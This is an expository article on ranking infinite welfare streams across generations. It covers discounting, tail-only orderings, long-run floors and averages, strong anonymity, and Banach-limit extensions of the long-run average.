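# Ranking infinite futures by the long run alone, and the objections to ignoring early generations

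## What it means for a ranking to ignore the early periods

Anyone who compares climate policies, plans for nuclear waste or national savings rates has to weigh the welfare of people alive now against that of people who will live centuries later. Economists and philosophers often model each possible future as an endless sequence of numbers, one for the welfare of each generation, and look for a defensible way to rank the sequences. Some of the rankings they have proposed depend only on the long run, so changing the welfare of the first thousand generations, or the first million, does not change the ranking. This property follows from some principles that look attractive, including equal treatment of generations, and critics take it as a reason to give up at least one of those principles.

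One can use an endless sequence without believing that humanity will last forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives the usual rationale. A planner who stops the calculation after T years must still decide how much to leave behind in case the world continues, and can justify an amount only by valuing what comes after T. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) adds that anyone who is not absolutely certain that the future is finite still faces the infinite case.

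### Streams and orderings

A stream is an infinite sequence of welfare levels, starting with the present generation. In (1, 0, ½, ½, ½, ...) the present generation has welfare 1, the next has 0, and every generation after that has ½. In the examples below, welfare lies between 0 and 1, following Chichilnisky's *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996). In the model, as Lauwers (2014) sets it up in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, each generation lives for exactly one period, its number stands for the average well-being of its members, and population never changes. The model therefore leaves out inequality within a generation and the question of how many people there should be.

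For any T, the head of a stream is its first T terms and the tail is everything after them. With T = 2, the stream above has the head (1, 0) and the tail (½, ½, ½, ...).

An ordering of streams is transitive (if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c) and complete (it compares every pair). A partial ordering is transitive but may leave some pairs uncompared. A well-known example is the catching-up criterion, which goes back to work by Atsumi and von Weizsäcker in 1965. It counts one stream as at least as good as another if its running total is eventually never lower, or if any shortfall shrinks to zero. The criterion does not rank (½, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...), because the running totals are ½, ½, 1½, 1½, 2½, ... and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, ..., so the lead switches from one stream to the other every period and is always ½.

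Chichilnisky and Lauwers disagree about how serious these gaps in the ranking are. Chichilnisky wants a complete ordering, arguing that an indecisive criterion often leads to no choice. Lauwers prefers to start from partial orderings and accepts the gaps as a necessary drawback of an unbiased position.

### Discounting and Ramsey's complaint

The criterion that economists use most is complete. Discounted utilitarianism multiplies each later generation's welfare by a further factor δ below one and ranks streams by the sum. In the form that Nakamura (2025) uses in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, the value of a stream is

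$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the welfare of generation t and the factor (1 − δ) makes the weights add up to one. Part of the attraction is technical. The plain sum of (1, 1, 1, ...) is infinite, and so is the plain sum of (½, ½, ½, ...), so simple addition cannot separate them. Discounted values of bounded streams are always finite.

Discounting gives less weight to the welfare of later generations. At a discount of 1 per cent per period, as Nakamura points out, welfare a hundred periods away counts for only about 37 per cent of its actual value. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "the weakness of the imagination". He objected to counting an enjoyment for less merely because it comes later. He did not object to discounting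 money, as when someone who can borrow and lend at 5 per cent is as happy with £105 next year as with £100 today. Later in the same paper, he still worked through the discounted case, using a rate that halves the value of an enjoyment for each century of delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) discuss an earlier after-dinner talk in which he seems to favour discounting, and endorse a suggestion by the economist Ken-Ichi Akao that the talk expressed a personal discount rate and the paper a public one.

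### Axioms of equal treatment, improvement and continuity

Finite anonymity is the usual formal version of Ramsey's demand. It requires that rearranging the welfare levels of finitely many generations make a stream neither better nor worse. For example, (1, 0, ½, ½, ...) and (0, 1, ½, ½, ...) must be equally good. Discounted utilitarianism violates this requirement because it ranks the first stream higher. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025) argues that a swap between two generations should not matter to anyone who wants to avoid arbitrary discrimination, and repeated swaps produce any finite rearrangement.

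Strong anonymity goes much further by requiring that no rearrangement of the generations, even of infinitely many, make a stream better or worse. Lauwers gives the example of two streams, one that repeats ninety-nine 1s and a single 0 for ever, and another that repeats a single 1 and ninety-nine 0s. Both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can pair the 1s in order, do the same with the 0s, and turn either stream into the other by rearranging its generations. Strong anonymity therefore makes the streams equally good, although 99 per cent of generations do well in one and 1 per cent in the other.

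Pareto axioms concern improvements that leave no one worse off. Under strong Pareto, a stream is better if at least one generation gains and none loses, so (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) is better than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). Uniform Pareto is weaker, requiring a stream to rank higher only if every generation gains at least some fixed positive amount, as when everyone moves from 0.5 to 0.6. It does not settle the comparison between (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...). Every generation is better off in the first stream, but the gains shrink towards zero, so no fixed positive amount is below them all.

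Sup-norm continuity requires a strict ranking of two streams to survive all sufficiently small changes in welfare, with the same limit on the change for every generation. (The "sup norm" measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them at any date.) Discounted utilitarianism meets this requirement because, if two streams have discounted values 0.1 apart, changing each generation's welfare by less than 0.05 moves each value by less than 0.05 and cannot reverse the ranking. A rule that ranks streams by their long-run average and breaks ties by the first generation's welfare fails. It places (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), but raising everyone in the second stream to any positive welfare level, however small, gives that stream the higher average and reverses the ranking.

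### Tail-only orderings and the dictatorship of the future

A tail-only ordering is indifferent between any two streams that differ in only finitely many periods. Sakai (2016), in *Limit representations of intergenerational equity*, calls this property "head insensitivity". The standard examples rank streams by their long-run average or by their long-run floor, roughly the highest level that welfare eventually stays above.

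The word "early" can mislead, because there is no date at which the early periods end. A stream's rank can change only if infinitely many periods change, so changing the first generation alone, or the trillionth, makes no difference. The definition also doesn't specify which tails are better. An ordering that ranks all streams equally is tail-only, and so is one that ranks lower long-run averages above higher ones. Uniform Pareto excludes both.

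Chichilnisky approached the same idea through strict preferences and named it "dictatorship of the future". To state her condition, write $g_{\le K}\,u_{>K}$ for the stream that follows g up to period K and u afterwards. An ordering is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever it ranks u strictly above v, there is a threshold N, depending only on u and v, such that for every K greater than N and for all streams g and h,

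$$g_{\le K}\,u_{>K}\ \text{ is strictly better than }\ h_{\le K}\,v_{>K}.$$

In words, the preference still holds however the heads of the two streams are replaced, provided the replaced heads are long enough. Her formula also includes the converse, which is automatic because the original heads are among the possible replacements. Lauwers's survey misprints the axiom, giving both new streams the tail of u. No ordering with any strict preference could satisfy that version, since g and h may be the same stream.

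Chichilnisky also informally describes the condition as insensitivity to the welfare of any finite number of generations, which is the tail-only property. For complete orderings, the condition and the tail-only property are equivalent.

Suppose a tail-only ordering ranks u strictly above v. If we replace the first K terms of u with any values, the result differs from u in at most K periods, so it is exactly as good as u. The same is true of v. By transitivity, the altered u is strictly better than the altered v. This holds for every K and every choice of replacement values, so the ordering is a dictatorship of the future, and the threshold N can be zero.

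Now suppose an ordering is a dictatorship of the future, and let u and v be two streams that coincide after period T. If they were not equally good, then by completeness one of them, say u, would be strictly better. By the axiom, there would then be a threshold N. For any K larger than both N and T, giving the two streams the same new head of length K makes them identical, because they already coincide after T. The axiom would then require this stream to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible. Hence u and v are equally good.

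The second half requires completeness. A partial ordering could place u above v exactly when, from some date on, every generation is better off in u than in v by at least some fixed amount, and leave all other pairs of distinct streams uncompared. All its strict preferences would survive any change of heads. But it would not compare (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), which a tail-only ordering must rank as equally good.

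### Two consequences

Every tail-only ordering satisfies finite anonymity, because swapping finitely many generations changes only finitely many terms, and such a change never affects the ranking. This is a rather weak form of equal treatment, however, since every generation gets zero weight. Chichilnisky traces the problem to the step from finite to infinite populations. With N generations, each can have weight 1/N, but these weights go to zero as N grows without limit. Finite anonymity does not by itself require ignoring the early generations. The catching-up criterion also satisfies it, yet ranks (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) above (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), because at every date the running total is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

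Every tail-only ordering also violates strong Pareto, as the same pair of streams shows. They differ in one period, so they tie, although one generation is better off and none is worse off. Raising the welfare of the first trillion generations from 0 to 1 in one stream would not break the tie. Nakamura shows that if the ordering also satisfies two more of the axioms, uniform Pareto and sup-norm continuity, it may tie a stream with another in which no generation is better off, but it never ranks the first stream lower. Adding 1/k to every generation's welfare in the first stream makes it strictly better than the other by uniform Pareto. As k grows, the added welfare shrinks to zero, and continuity implies that the first stream is at least as good as the other even without it.

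### Dictatorship of the present

The opposite extreme, a dictatorship of the present, is defined similarly. Whenever u is strictly better than v, there is a threshold N such that, for every K greater than N, u remains strictly better no matter what replaces everything after period K in either stream. The welfare of generations after that threshold therefore cannot reverse the preference.

Discounted utilitarianism is the prime example. The weights on all generations after period K add up to δ^K, so with welfare between 0 and 1, changing what happens after K in both streams can shrink the difference between their discounted values by at most 2δ^K. Suppose δ is 0.99 and the values differ by 0.01. By the 528th generation, 2δ^K has fallen below 0.01, and nothing that happens afterwards can reverse the ranking. The argument requires a ceiling on welfare, because otherwise a large enough later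 windfall could always outweigh the discount.

The two dictatorships differ in whether the generations they neglect can break ties. Distant generations can still do so under discounting. For example, a stream with a single 1 at generation 1,000 and 0 everywhere else has a slightly higher discounted value than (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), and discounted utilitarianism satisfies strong Pareto in general. Under a dictatorship of the future, early generations cannot break ties, because two distinct streams can have exactly the same tail. Heads are different in this respect, since two distinct streams must differ at some finite date and a long enough head will include it.

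Chichilnisky rejects both dictatorships and proposes a criterion that adds a discounted sum to a term for the long run. Lauwers uses the example of a forest to show how far apart the two extremes are. If every generation cuts at a sustainable rate, each has welfare 0.25 for ever. Under another plan, n generations hold back and have welfare 0.1 while the forest expands a little, the next n cut at full capacity and have 1, and the forest then dies, leaving every later generation with 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best choice of n is 79, and the plan that destroys the forest has a discounted value of about 0.30, against 0.25 for the plan that preserves it. A tail-only ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto ranks the plans the other way round. The destructive plan differs in only 158 periods from a future in which every generation has welfare 0, so it is no better than that future, and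 a constant 0.25 is better than both.

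## Ranking by limits, long-run floors and long-run averages

Early generations make no difference to any tail-only ordering, but different tail-only orderings can rank the same tails differently. Four streams illustrate most of these differences. The delayed stream has 1,000 zeros followed by ones for ever. The constant stream gives every generation 0.9. The alternating stream is (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). The squares stream has 0 at every date that is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16, ...) and 1 at all other dates.

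| Stream | Limit | Long-run floor | Long-run ceiling | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | none | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Squares | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four rules put the delayed stream above the constant one, although its first thousand generations have 0 instead of 0.9.

### Limits

A stream has the limit L if welfare eventually stays as close to L as one likes. Formally, for every margin ε > 0 there is a date N such that

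$$|u_t-L|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } t>N .$$

Replacing the first million terms of a stream does not change its limit. Ranking by limits therefore compares streams only by the level at which welfare settles, however long that takes. A stream with the limit 1 would still have that limit if it began with a trillion zeros. The stream (1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ...) has the limit 0, so it ties with (0, 0, 0, 0, ...), even though every generation is better off in the first stream.

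Ranking streams by their limits gives only a partial ordering, because many streams have no limit. If a stream does have a limit L, its long-run floor, ceiling and average all equal L. For any ε > 0, welfare stays within ε of L from some date on, so the floor and ceiling lie within ε of L. The average does too, because the effect of earlier terms on it shrinks to zero. The three rules can therefore disagree about two streams only when at least one of the streams has no limit.

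### Floors and ceilings

The long-run floor, which mathematicians call the limit inferior, is

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}u_t=\lim_{T\to\infty}\Bigl(\inf_{t>T}u_t\Bigr).$$

The expression in brackets, the infimum of the tail, is the highest level that no generation after T falls below. It never falls as T grows, because raising T only removes generations from the tail, and since welfare is capped at 1, it must converge. In the delayed stream it is 0 for T below 1,000 and 1 from then on. In the alternating stream it is always 0. Changing the first K terms affects the infimum only for T below K, so the limit stays the same.

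This rule differs from the one that ranks streams by the infimum of the whole stream, which economists associate with John Rawls, the philosopher who argued for giving priority to the worst off. The infimum of the delayed stream is 0, so the infimum rule ranks it below the constant stream. Raising all the zeros to 1 would reverse that ranking, so the infimum rule is not tail-only. The floor rule also ranks streams by their bad outcomes, but counts only outcomes that recur for ever.

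The generations that set the long-run floor can recur very rarely. About √T of the first T dates are perfect squares, so the generations with 0 in the squares stream make up 10 per cent of the first hundred, 1 per cent of the first 10,000 and 0.1 per cent of the first million. Their share goes to zero, but the floor is still 0, so the rule ties this stream with one in which everybody has 0 for ever. It also ties the alternating stream, in which half of all generations do well, with permanent misery.

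The floor also makes it hard to assess policies one at a time. Lauwers points out that it is not additive, since (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) each have a floor of 0 but their sum has a floor of 1. Suppose everyone starts at 0, and one project would give 1 to every odd-numbered generation and another would give 1 to every even-numbered generation. Neither project alone would raise the floor, but both together would raise it to 1, the highest possible value.

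The long-run ceiling, or limit superior, is the mirror image:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}u_t=\lim_{T\to\infty}\Bigl(\sup_{t>T}u_t\Bigr),$$

where the supremum is the lowest level that no generation after T exceeds. Early terms drop out for the same reason as before. The ceiling rewards peaks that keep coming back, and these can be just as rare as the low points that set a floor. A stream with 1 at the perfect squares and 0 everywhere else has the ceiling 1, and so ranks above a constant 0.9. As an ethical criterion this has little to recommend it.

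A planner could also combine the two numbers, for example by taking the midpoint between floor and ceiling. Sakai's representation theorem singles out rules of this type, where the combining function can be any continuous function that increases whenever both floor and ceiling do. The midpoint rule gives ½ to the alternating stream, which seems reasonable, but it also gives ½ to the squares stream. No function of the floor and ceiling can separate these two streams, because both have floor 0 and ceiling 1. Sakai proves that every ordering in this class ties any stream with one that alternates between that stream's floor and ceiling, so these orderings ignore how often welfare is high or low.

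### The long-run average

The long-run average does take account of frequency. Write $\mu_T$ for the average welfare of the first T generations. The long-run average is then

$$\mu_\infty=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mu_T=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t .$$

If welfare lies between 0 and 1, changing the first K terms changes the running total by at most K, and so changes the average over T generations by at most K/T, which goes to zero as T grows. In the delayed stream, the average is 1 − 1,000/T once the zeros end. It reaches ½ at generation 2,000, 0.9 at generation 10,000 and 0.99 at generation 100,000.

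For the squares stream, $\mu_T$ is roughly 1 − 1/√T, so the long-run average is 1, the same as if every generation had 1. The average rule therefore ignores more than the tail-only property requires. Lowering the welfare of infinitely many generations from 1 to 0 makes no difference, provided that they become rare enough. The floor therefore ranks the constant stream of 0.9 above the squares stream (0.9 to 0), while the average ranks it below (0.9 to 1).

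Neither verdict is obviously right. The floor lets a minority of generations outweigh all the others even as its share shrinks toward zero. The average gives that minority no weight, even though it contains infinitely many destitute generations. Someone who finds both verdicts unacceptable objects to these particular rules as well as to the neglect of early generations.

The average has a gap of its own. In some bounded streams the running average never settles, and ranking those streams takes further assumptions.

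### The average as the limit of discounting

The average is closely related to discounted utilitarianism, the criterion it might seem furthest from. Nakamura shows that if a stream has a long-run average, its normalised discounted value approaches that average as the discount factor δ approaches one:

$$\lim_{\delta\to1}\,(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_t=\mu_\infty .$$

The mathematician Georg Frobenius proved the result in 1880. One way to see why it holds is to write each generation's welfare as the difference between two successive running totals and then collect terms. This turns the discounted value into a weighted average of the finite-horizon averages:

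$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_t=\sum_{T=1}^{\infty}w_T\,\mu_T,\qquad w_T=(1-\delta)^2\,T\,\delta^{T-1}.$$

The weights $w_T$ are positive and add up to one. As δ approaches one, the combined weight of the first $n$ horizons goes to zero for any fixed $n$, so nearly all the weight falls on long horizons, where $\mu_T$ is close to the long-run average.

The approach can be slow, as the discounted values of the four streams show:

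| Stream | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 0.905 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternating | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.500 | ½ |
| Squares | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

The delayed stream has the discounted value δ¹⁰⁰⁰. This is higher than the constant stream's value only when δ exceeds about 0.999895, meaning a discount rate below roughly 0.01 per cent per generation. Hardly any economist who discounts would use a rate that low, so in practice the two criteria lead to opposite conclusions about a sacrifice of this length.

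Every discounted ranking of bounded streams is a dictatorship of the present, but as δ approaches one, the discounted values converge to a rule that is a dictatorship of the future. For any δ below one, (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) ranks above (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) by 1 − δ, the weight of the first generation. In the limit this margin is zero and the streams tie. Bringing δ closer to one makes the weights of any two given generations more nearly equal by spreading the same total weight over more generations. The first 69 generations have half the total weight when δ is 0.99, and the first 6,930 or so have half when δ is 0.9999.

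The normalising factor (1 − δ) causes the tie. Without it, the discounted sums of (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 0, 0, 0, ...) differ by exactly 1 at every δ, and therefore also in the limit. One can therefore let δ approach one and still count single generations by taking the limit of the difference between two sums instead of the limit of each normalised value. Nakamura contrasts the average with work by Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) on limits of discounted utilitarianism, which keeps a stronger Pareto axiom but gives up completeness and continuity.

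### Axioms that lead to the floor or the average

The choice between floors and averages depends partly on how we can compare welfare across generations. In *Rawlsian equity and generalised utilitarianism with an infinite population*, Lauwers (1996) derived the infimum rule from axioms that include anonymity, and discounted utilitarianism from axioms that include strong Pareto. The infimum rule needs only ordinal level comparability, which lets us tell which of two generations is better off but not by how much, whereas discounting needs cardinal unit comparability, which lets us compare the sizes of gains and losses across generations.

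The long-run floor, like the infimum, depends only on the order of welfare levels, while the long-run average, like discounting, also depends on the size of the differences between them. Take a constant stream of 0.6 and a stream that alternates between 0 and 1, with averages 0.6 and ½. If the numbers carry only ordinal information, we can square them, because squaring preserves every comparison of levels. The alternating stream's average is still ½, but the constant stream falls to 0.36 and now ranks lower by average. The floors go from 0.6 and 0 to 0.36 and 0, so the ranking by floors doesn't change. Someone who doubts that we can measure how much better off one generation is than another has a reason to prefer the floor.

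That reason also allows rules other than the long-run floor. Chambers (2009), in *Intergenerational equity*, showed that three conditions leave exactly four numerical rules: the infimum, the supremum, the long-run floor and the long-run ceiling. The conditions are invariance to ordinal transformations such as squaring, a weak form of monotonicity, and an invariance condition on joining streams. Alcantud and García-Sanz (2009), in *A comment on "Intergenerational equity"*, call the last condition reinforcement and show that each of the four rules follows from the three conditions plus one suitable axiom. Only the floor and the ceiling are tail-only, so these conditions support ignoring early generations only if a further axiom excludes the infimum.

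Concern for equality between individual generations does not settle the choice between floors and ceilings either. Lauwers's survey lists Hammond equity among the axioms that the infimum and the floor satisfy. If a better-off generation loses and a worse-off one gains, while the first stays ahead and everyone else is unaffected, this axiom requires the new stream to be at least as good as the old one, however large the loss and however small the gain. The supremum violates the axiom, because replacing (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) with (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0, ...) lowers it from 1 to 0.6. But every tail-only ordering satisfies it, including the ranking by ceilings, because changing two generations always leaves a tie. An argument for floors over ceilings therefore has to use judgements about infinitely many generations at once, such as a preference for a constant ½ over the alternating stream.

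Nakamura's axioms for the average show which conditions must be added to exclude the floor. On the set of bounded streams that have a long-run average, the average is the only complete ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto, finite anonymity, sup-norm continuity and two further conditions. The first, one-generation additivity, requires that adding the same amount to one generation's welfare in both streams leave their ranking unchanged. The second, mean consistency, involves replacing the welfare of every generation after T with the average of its own stream up to T. If the first modified stream is at least as good as the second for all sufficiently large T, then the same must be true of the original streams.

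The derivation starts from finite anonymity and one-generation additivity, which together imply that moving welfare between generations makes no difference if the total stays the same. We can therefore spread the welfare of the first T generations evenly, making each extended stream constant at its average. Uniform Pareto ranks these constant streams by their levels, mean consistency extends the ranking to the original streams, and continuity covers the case of equal averages.

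The floor satisfies all of these axioms except mean consistency. The running average of the squares stream stays above 0.9 after generation 100. Its extended versions therefore have a higher floor than the constant 0.9, so mean consistency requires the squares stream to be at least as good, but the floor rule ranks it lower. A critic could fairly reply that replacing an unknown future with the average so far already moves towards averaging, and Nakamura concedes that the use of averages is open to criticism. The theorem shows what someone who chooses the average over the floor has to accept, but it gives defenders of the floor little reason to change their minds.

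### Rearranging infinitely many generations

The rules also differ on strong anonymity, which the floor and ceiling rules satisfy and the average rule violates. The axiom requires Lauwers's two repeating streams of 1s and 0s to be ranked equally, although 99 per cent of generations are at 1 in one stream and 1 per cent in the other. Both streams have a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, so the floor and ceiling rules rank them equally. Their averages are 0.99 and 0.01, so the average rule ranks the first stream higher.

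The rearrangement that turns one stream into the other moves some generations very far in time. The thousandth generation with welfare 1 lives at date 99,901 in the 1 per cent stream, but at date 1,010 in the 99 per cent stream. To fill the early dates with 1s, the rearrangement must take them from ever further in the future, which is always possible because there are infinitely many. The same method turns any stream of 0s and 1s that contains infinitely many of each into any other such stream. Strong anonymity therefore also ranks the alternating stream and the squares stream as equal, and both as equal to a stream in which one generation in a billion does well.

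Some rearrangements even make every generation better off. Lauwers reports an example by Fleurbaey and Michel (2003) in which the generations are listed in the order ..., 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, ..., and welfare rises steadily from near 0 on the far left to near 1 on the far right. Moving every welfare level one place to the left gives each generation the higher level of its right-hand neighbour. The same levels occur as before, so strong anonymity requires the two streams to be ranked as equally good. This ranking does not violate uniform Pareto, because the gains shrink towards zero in both directions.

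The best reason for accepting such ties is that positions in a list of people may be arbitrary labels, and a ranking should not depend on arbitrary labels. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2020), in *Treating future people impartially implies avoiding future lives with low well-being*, point out that climate policies change who is born. The hundredth person under one policy is then not the hundredth person under another, and there is no natural way to pair people across the two futures. The argument is weaker when the positions are dates, as they are in a stream. Even if two policies lead to different people, both futures contain a hundredth century, and it makes sense to ask what share of the centuries up to a given date goes well.

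Strong anonymity alone does not force a ranking to ignore early generations, since the infimum rule satisfies it and can respond to the first generation. Asheim and colleagues find that under four more axioms, including continuity, a gain to a single person can count only if all but finitely many others are better off than that person by more than some fixed amount. So a gain to one of the thousand generations at 0 in the delayed stream may count, but a gain to a single generation in the alternating stream cannot.

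Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2026), in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance*, construct a strongly anonymous rule of this kind without continuity. They list the fractions between 0 and 1 in a fixed order, beginning ½, ⅓, ⅔, ¾, and count how many generations fall below each one. The stream with fewer generations below ½ is better. If the counts are equal, the rule compares the counts for ⅓, and so on down the list. The delayed stream has 1,000 generations below ½ and the constant 0.9 has none, so the constant stream wins, contrary to all the tail-only rules in the first table. Raising a single early zero to 1 lowers the count to 999 and improves the delayed stream. However, tiny differences in welfare can reverse the ranking. A constant ½ beats (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) because it has no generation below ½ and the other stream has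 one, but a constant 0.4999 loses to that stream because it has infinitely many generations below ½.

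## Extending the long-run average to every stream

Some bounded streams have no long-run average. The doubling stream, for example, consists of alternating blocks of ones and zeros, each twice as long as the block before:

$$1,\;0,0,\;1,1,1,1,\;0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,\;\ldots$$

Every block is one period longer than all the earlier blocks together, so it pulls the running average a long way towards its own value. At the end of each block of zeros (dates 3, 15, 63 and so on), the average is exactly 1/3. At the end of successive blocks of ones, it is 0.714 (date 7), 0.677 (date 31) and 0.669 (date 127), approaching 2/3. The average keeps swinging between these levels, so long-run averages cannot rank the doubling stream against a constant ½.

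Blocks that lengthen more slowly do not have this effect. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, illustrates the gap with two streams that in fact have long-run averages. Their blocks have lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, with one stream starting with ones and the other with zeros. The hundredth block covers only 2 per cent of the dates up to its end, and later blocks cover even less, so both running averages converge to ½ and the streams tie. The stream that starts with ones, called the lengthening stream below, is still a useful test case.

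### Banach limits

A Banach limit gives a value to every bounded stream, including those with no average. It is a function Λ with four properties:

- It is linear: Λ(au + bv) = aΛ(u) + bΛ(v) for all numbers a and b.
- It is monotone: if no generation is worse off in u than in v, then Λ(u) ≥ Λ(v).
- It is normalised: Λ(1, 1, 1, ...) = 1.
- It is shift-invariant: deleting the first term of a stream leaves its value unchanged.

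Shift-invariance makes the ordering depend only on the tails of the streams. Suppose two streams differ only in their first K periods. Deleting the first term K times leaves the same stream in both cases and doesn't change either value, so the two original streams have equal value.

Shift-invariance and linearity also fix the value of the alternating stream. Deleting the first term of a = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) gives b = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), so Λ(a) = Λ(b). The sum a + b is (1, 1, 1, ...), which has the value 1. So 2Λ(a) = 1, and the alternating stream has the value ½. The same method gives any repeating stream its average over one cycle.

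For other streams, the value must lie between the long-run floor and the long-run ceiling. If we delete enough early terms, the remaining terms never fall more than ε below the floor, so by monotonicity and normalisation the value is at least the floor minus ε. The argument for the ceiling is the same. A Banach limit therefore equals a stream's ordinary limit whenever that limit exists.

### Limits along an ultrafilter

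Mathematicians can build Banach limits from a free ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of dates count as large. For any set of dates, either the set or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, any set that contains a large set is large, and no finite set is large. The limit of a stream along the ultrafilter is the number L such that, for every margin ε > 0, welfare is within ε of L on a large set of dates. Every bounded stream has exactly one such limit.

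This limit is linear, monotone, normalised and tail-only, but it is not shift-invariant. The alternating stream (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) has welfare 1 at odd dates and 0 at even dates. Either the set of odd dates or the set of even dates is large, but not both, so the limit is either 1 or 0, and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) has the opposite value. One of the two streams therefore ranks level with permanent bliss and the other with permanent misery, and the choice of ultrafilter alone determines which is which. Jonsson and Voorneveld, in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018), list several authors whose anonymity axioms require the two streams to tie.

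Taking the ultrafilter limit of the running averages, rather than of the welfare levels, solves this problem. Lauwers (2010), in *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects*, uses this method to measure sets of dates. Deleting the first term changes the running average at date T by at most 1/T, so the limit is shift-invariant. The limit also equals the long-run average whenever that average exists.

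For other streams, the value depends on the ultrafilter. Lauwers considers the dates whose first digit is 1 (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199 and so on). Their share of all dates so far is 1/9 at date 999 and about 5/9 at date 1,999, and it keeps rising and falling between these levels. Every number from 1/9 to 5/9 is the limit of this share along some ultrafilter. Similarly, the doubling stream can have any value from 1/3 to 2/3.

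Some Banach limits differ from the long-run average even where it exists. One example treats the dates of each block of ones in the lengthening stream as a window, and assigns every stream the ultrafilter limit of its average welfare within these windows. Deleting a stream's first term moves every window by one period, which changes the averages by an amount that vanishes as the windows grow, so this is a Banach limit. It gives the lengthening stream the value 1, although half of its generations have welfare 0. A rule that extends the long-run average therefore has to satisfy conditions beyond those that define a Banach limit.

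### Nakamura's rules for all bounded streams

The previous section gave five axioms that lead to the average on streams that have one. Nakamura also works out which orderings of all bounded streams, including those with welfare outside the range from 0 to 1, satisfy these axioms. They are the orderings represented by a continuous function with three properties:

- It equals the long-run average wherever that exists.
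- It is tail-monotone, meaning that a stream has a higher value than another if, from some date on, every generation is better off by at least a fixed amount.
- It respects the catching-up criterion, so a stream that is at least as good by that criterion never has a lower value.

Many functions have these properties, and Nakamura gives four explicit examples. For bounded streams, two of them amount to the lower and upper limits of the running average. The other two are the lower and upper limits of the discounted value as δ approaches one. Their values for the doubling stream are:

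| Rule | Value of the doubling stream |
|---|---|
| Lower limit of the running average | 1/3 |
| Lower limit of the discounted value | about 0.497 |
| Upper limit of the discounted value | about 0.503 |
| Upper limit of the running average | 2/3 |

Discounting spreads its weight gradually over many blocks, which nearly cancels the swings but never removes them.

Nakamura also derives the average from a second set of axioms, which keeps uniform Pareto and continuity but otherwise relies on repeating streams. Rearranging generations within the cycle doesn't affect the ranking, and adding the same repeating stream to two others preserves their order. A consistency axiom extends the ranking to any two streams by comparing them with their first k terms repeated forever, then their first 2k terms, and so on. A more common consistency axiom, due to Fleurbaey and Michel, instead attaches the same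 tail to the first terms of both streams. It would be useless here because any ordering that depends only on tails ranks the resulting streams as equal, so the axiom would make all streams equally good.

The two sets of axioms allow the same orderings on the larger domain, although Nakamura suggests that they involve a trade-off there and leaves their exact relationship open. The second set leads to a fixed-step criterion, under which u is at least as good as v if, for some k, its running total is no lower at dates k, 2k, 3k and so on. Between those dates, u can fall behind only by a bounded amount. Adding any ε > 0 to every generation's welfare in u eventually makes up the difference, so the catching-up criterion ranks the improved stream at least as high as v. As ε shrinks to zero, continuity gives the same result for u itself. In the other direction, if u's running total is never lower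 after some date, then it is no lower at any multiple of that date. Tail-monotonicity follows from this result and uniform Pareto.

### Linear extensions and their bounds

None of the four explicit rules is linear. Let u be the doubling stream and v its mirror image, with ones and zeros exchanged. The lower limit of the running average gives u the value 1/3, so u ranks below a constant stream of 0.4. Adding the same benefits, v, to both streams reverses the ranking, because the first becomes a constant 1 while the second has the value 0.4 + 1/3, or about 0.73.

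Full additivity excludes such reversals by requiring that adding any common stream preserve the ranking. Nakamura shows that if this axiom replaces one-generation additivity, the remaining orderings are exactly those represented by a linear function W with

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\mu_T(u)\;\le\;W(u)\;\le\;\limsup_{T\to\infty}\mu_T(u),$$

where $\mu_T(u)$ is the average welfare of the first T generations in u. To see where the lower bound comes from, take any constant c below the lower limit. The running average of u eventually stays above c, so the catching-up criterion ranks u at least as high as the constant stream, and W(u) is at least c. Applying this result to the stream −u gives the upper bound.

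All these functions are Banach limits, but they do not include the Banach limit that gives the lengthening stream the value 1, because both bounds for that stream are ½. Full additivity combined with the second set of axioms gives bounds that use the running average only at every k-th date. Nakamura calls these bounds more stringent, but for a bounded stream they equal the first pair, because the change in the average between those dates shrinks to zero.

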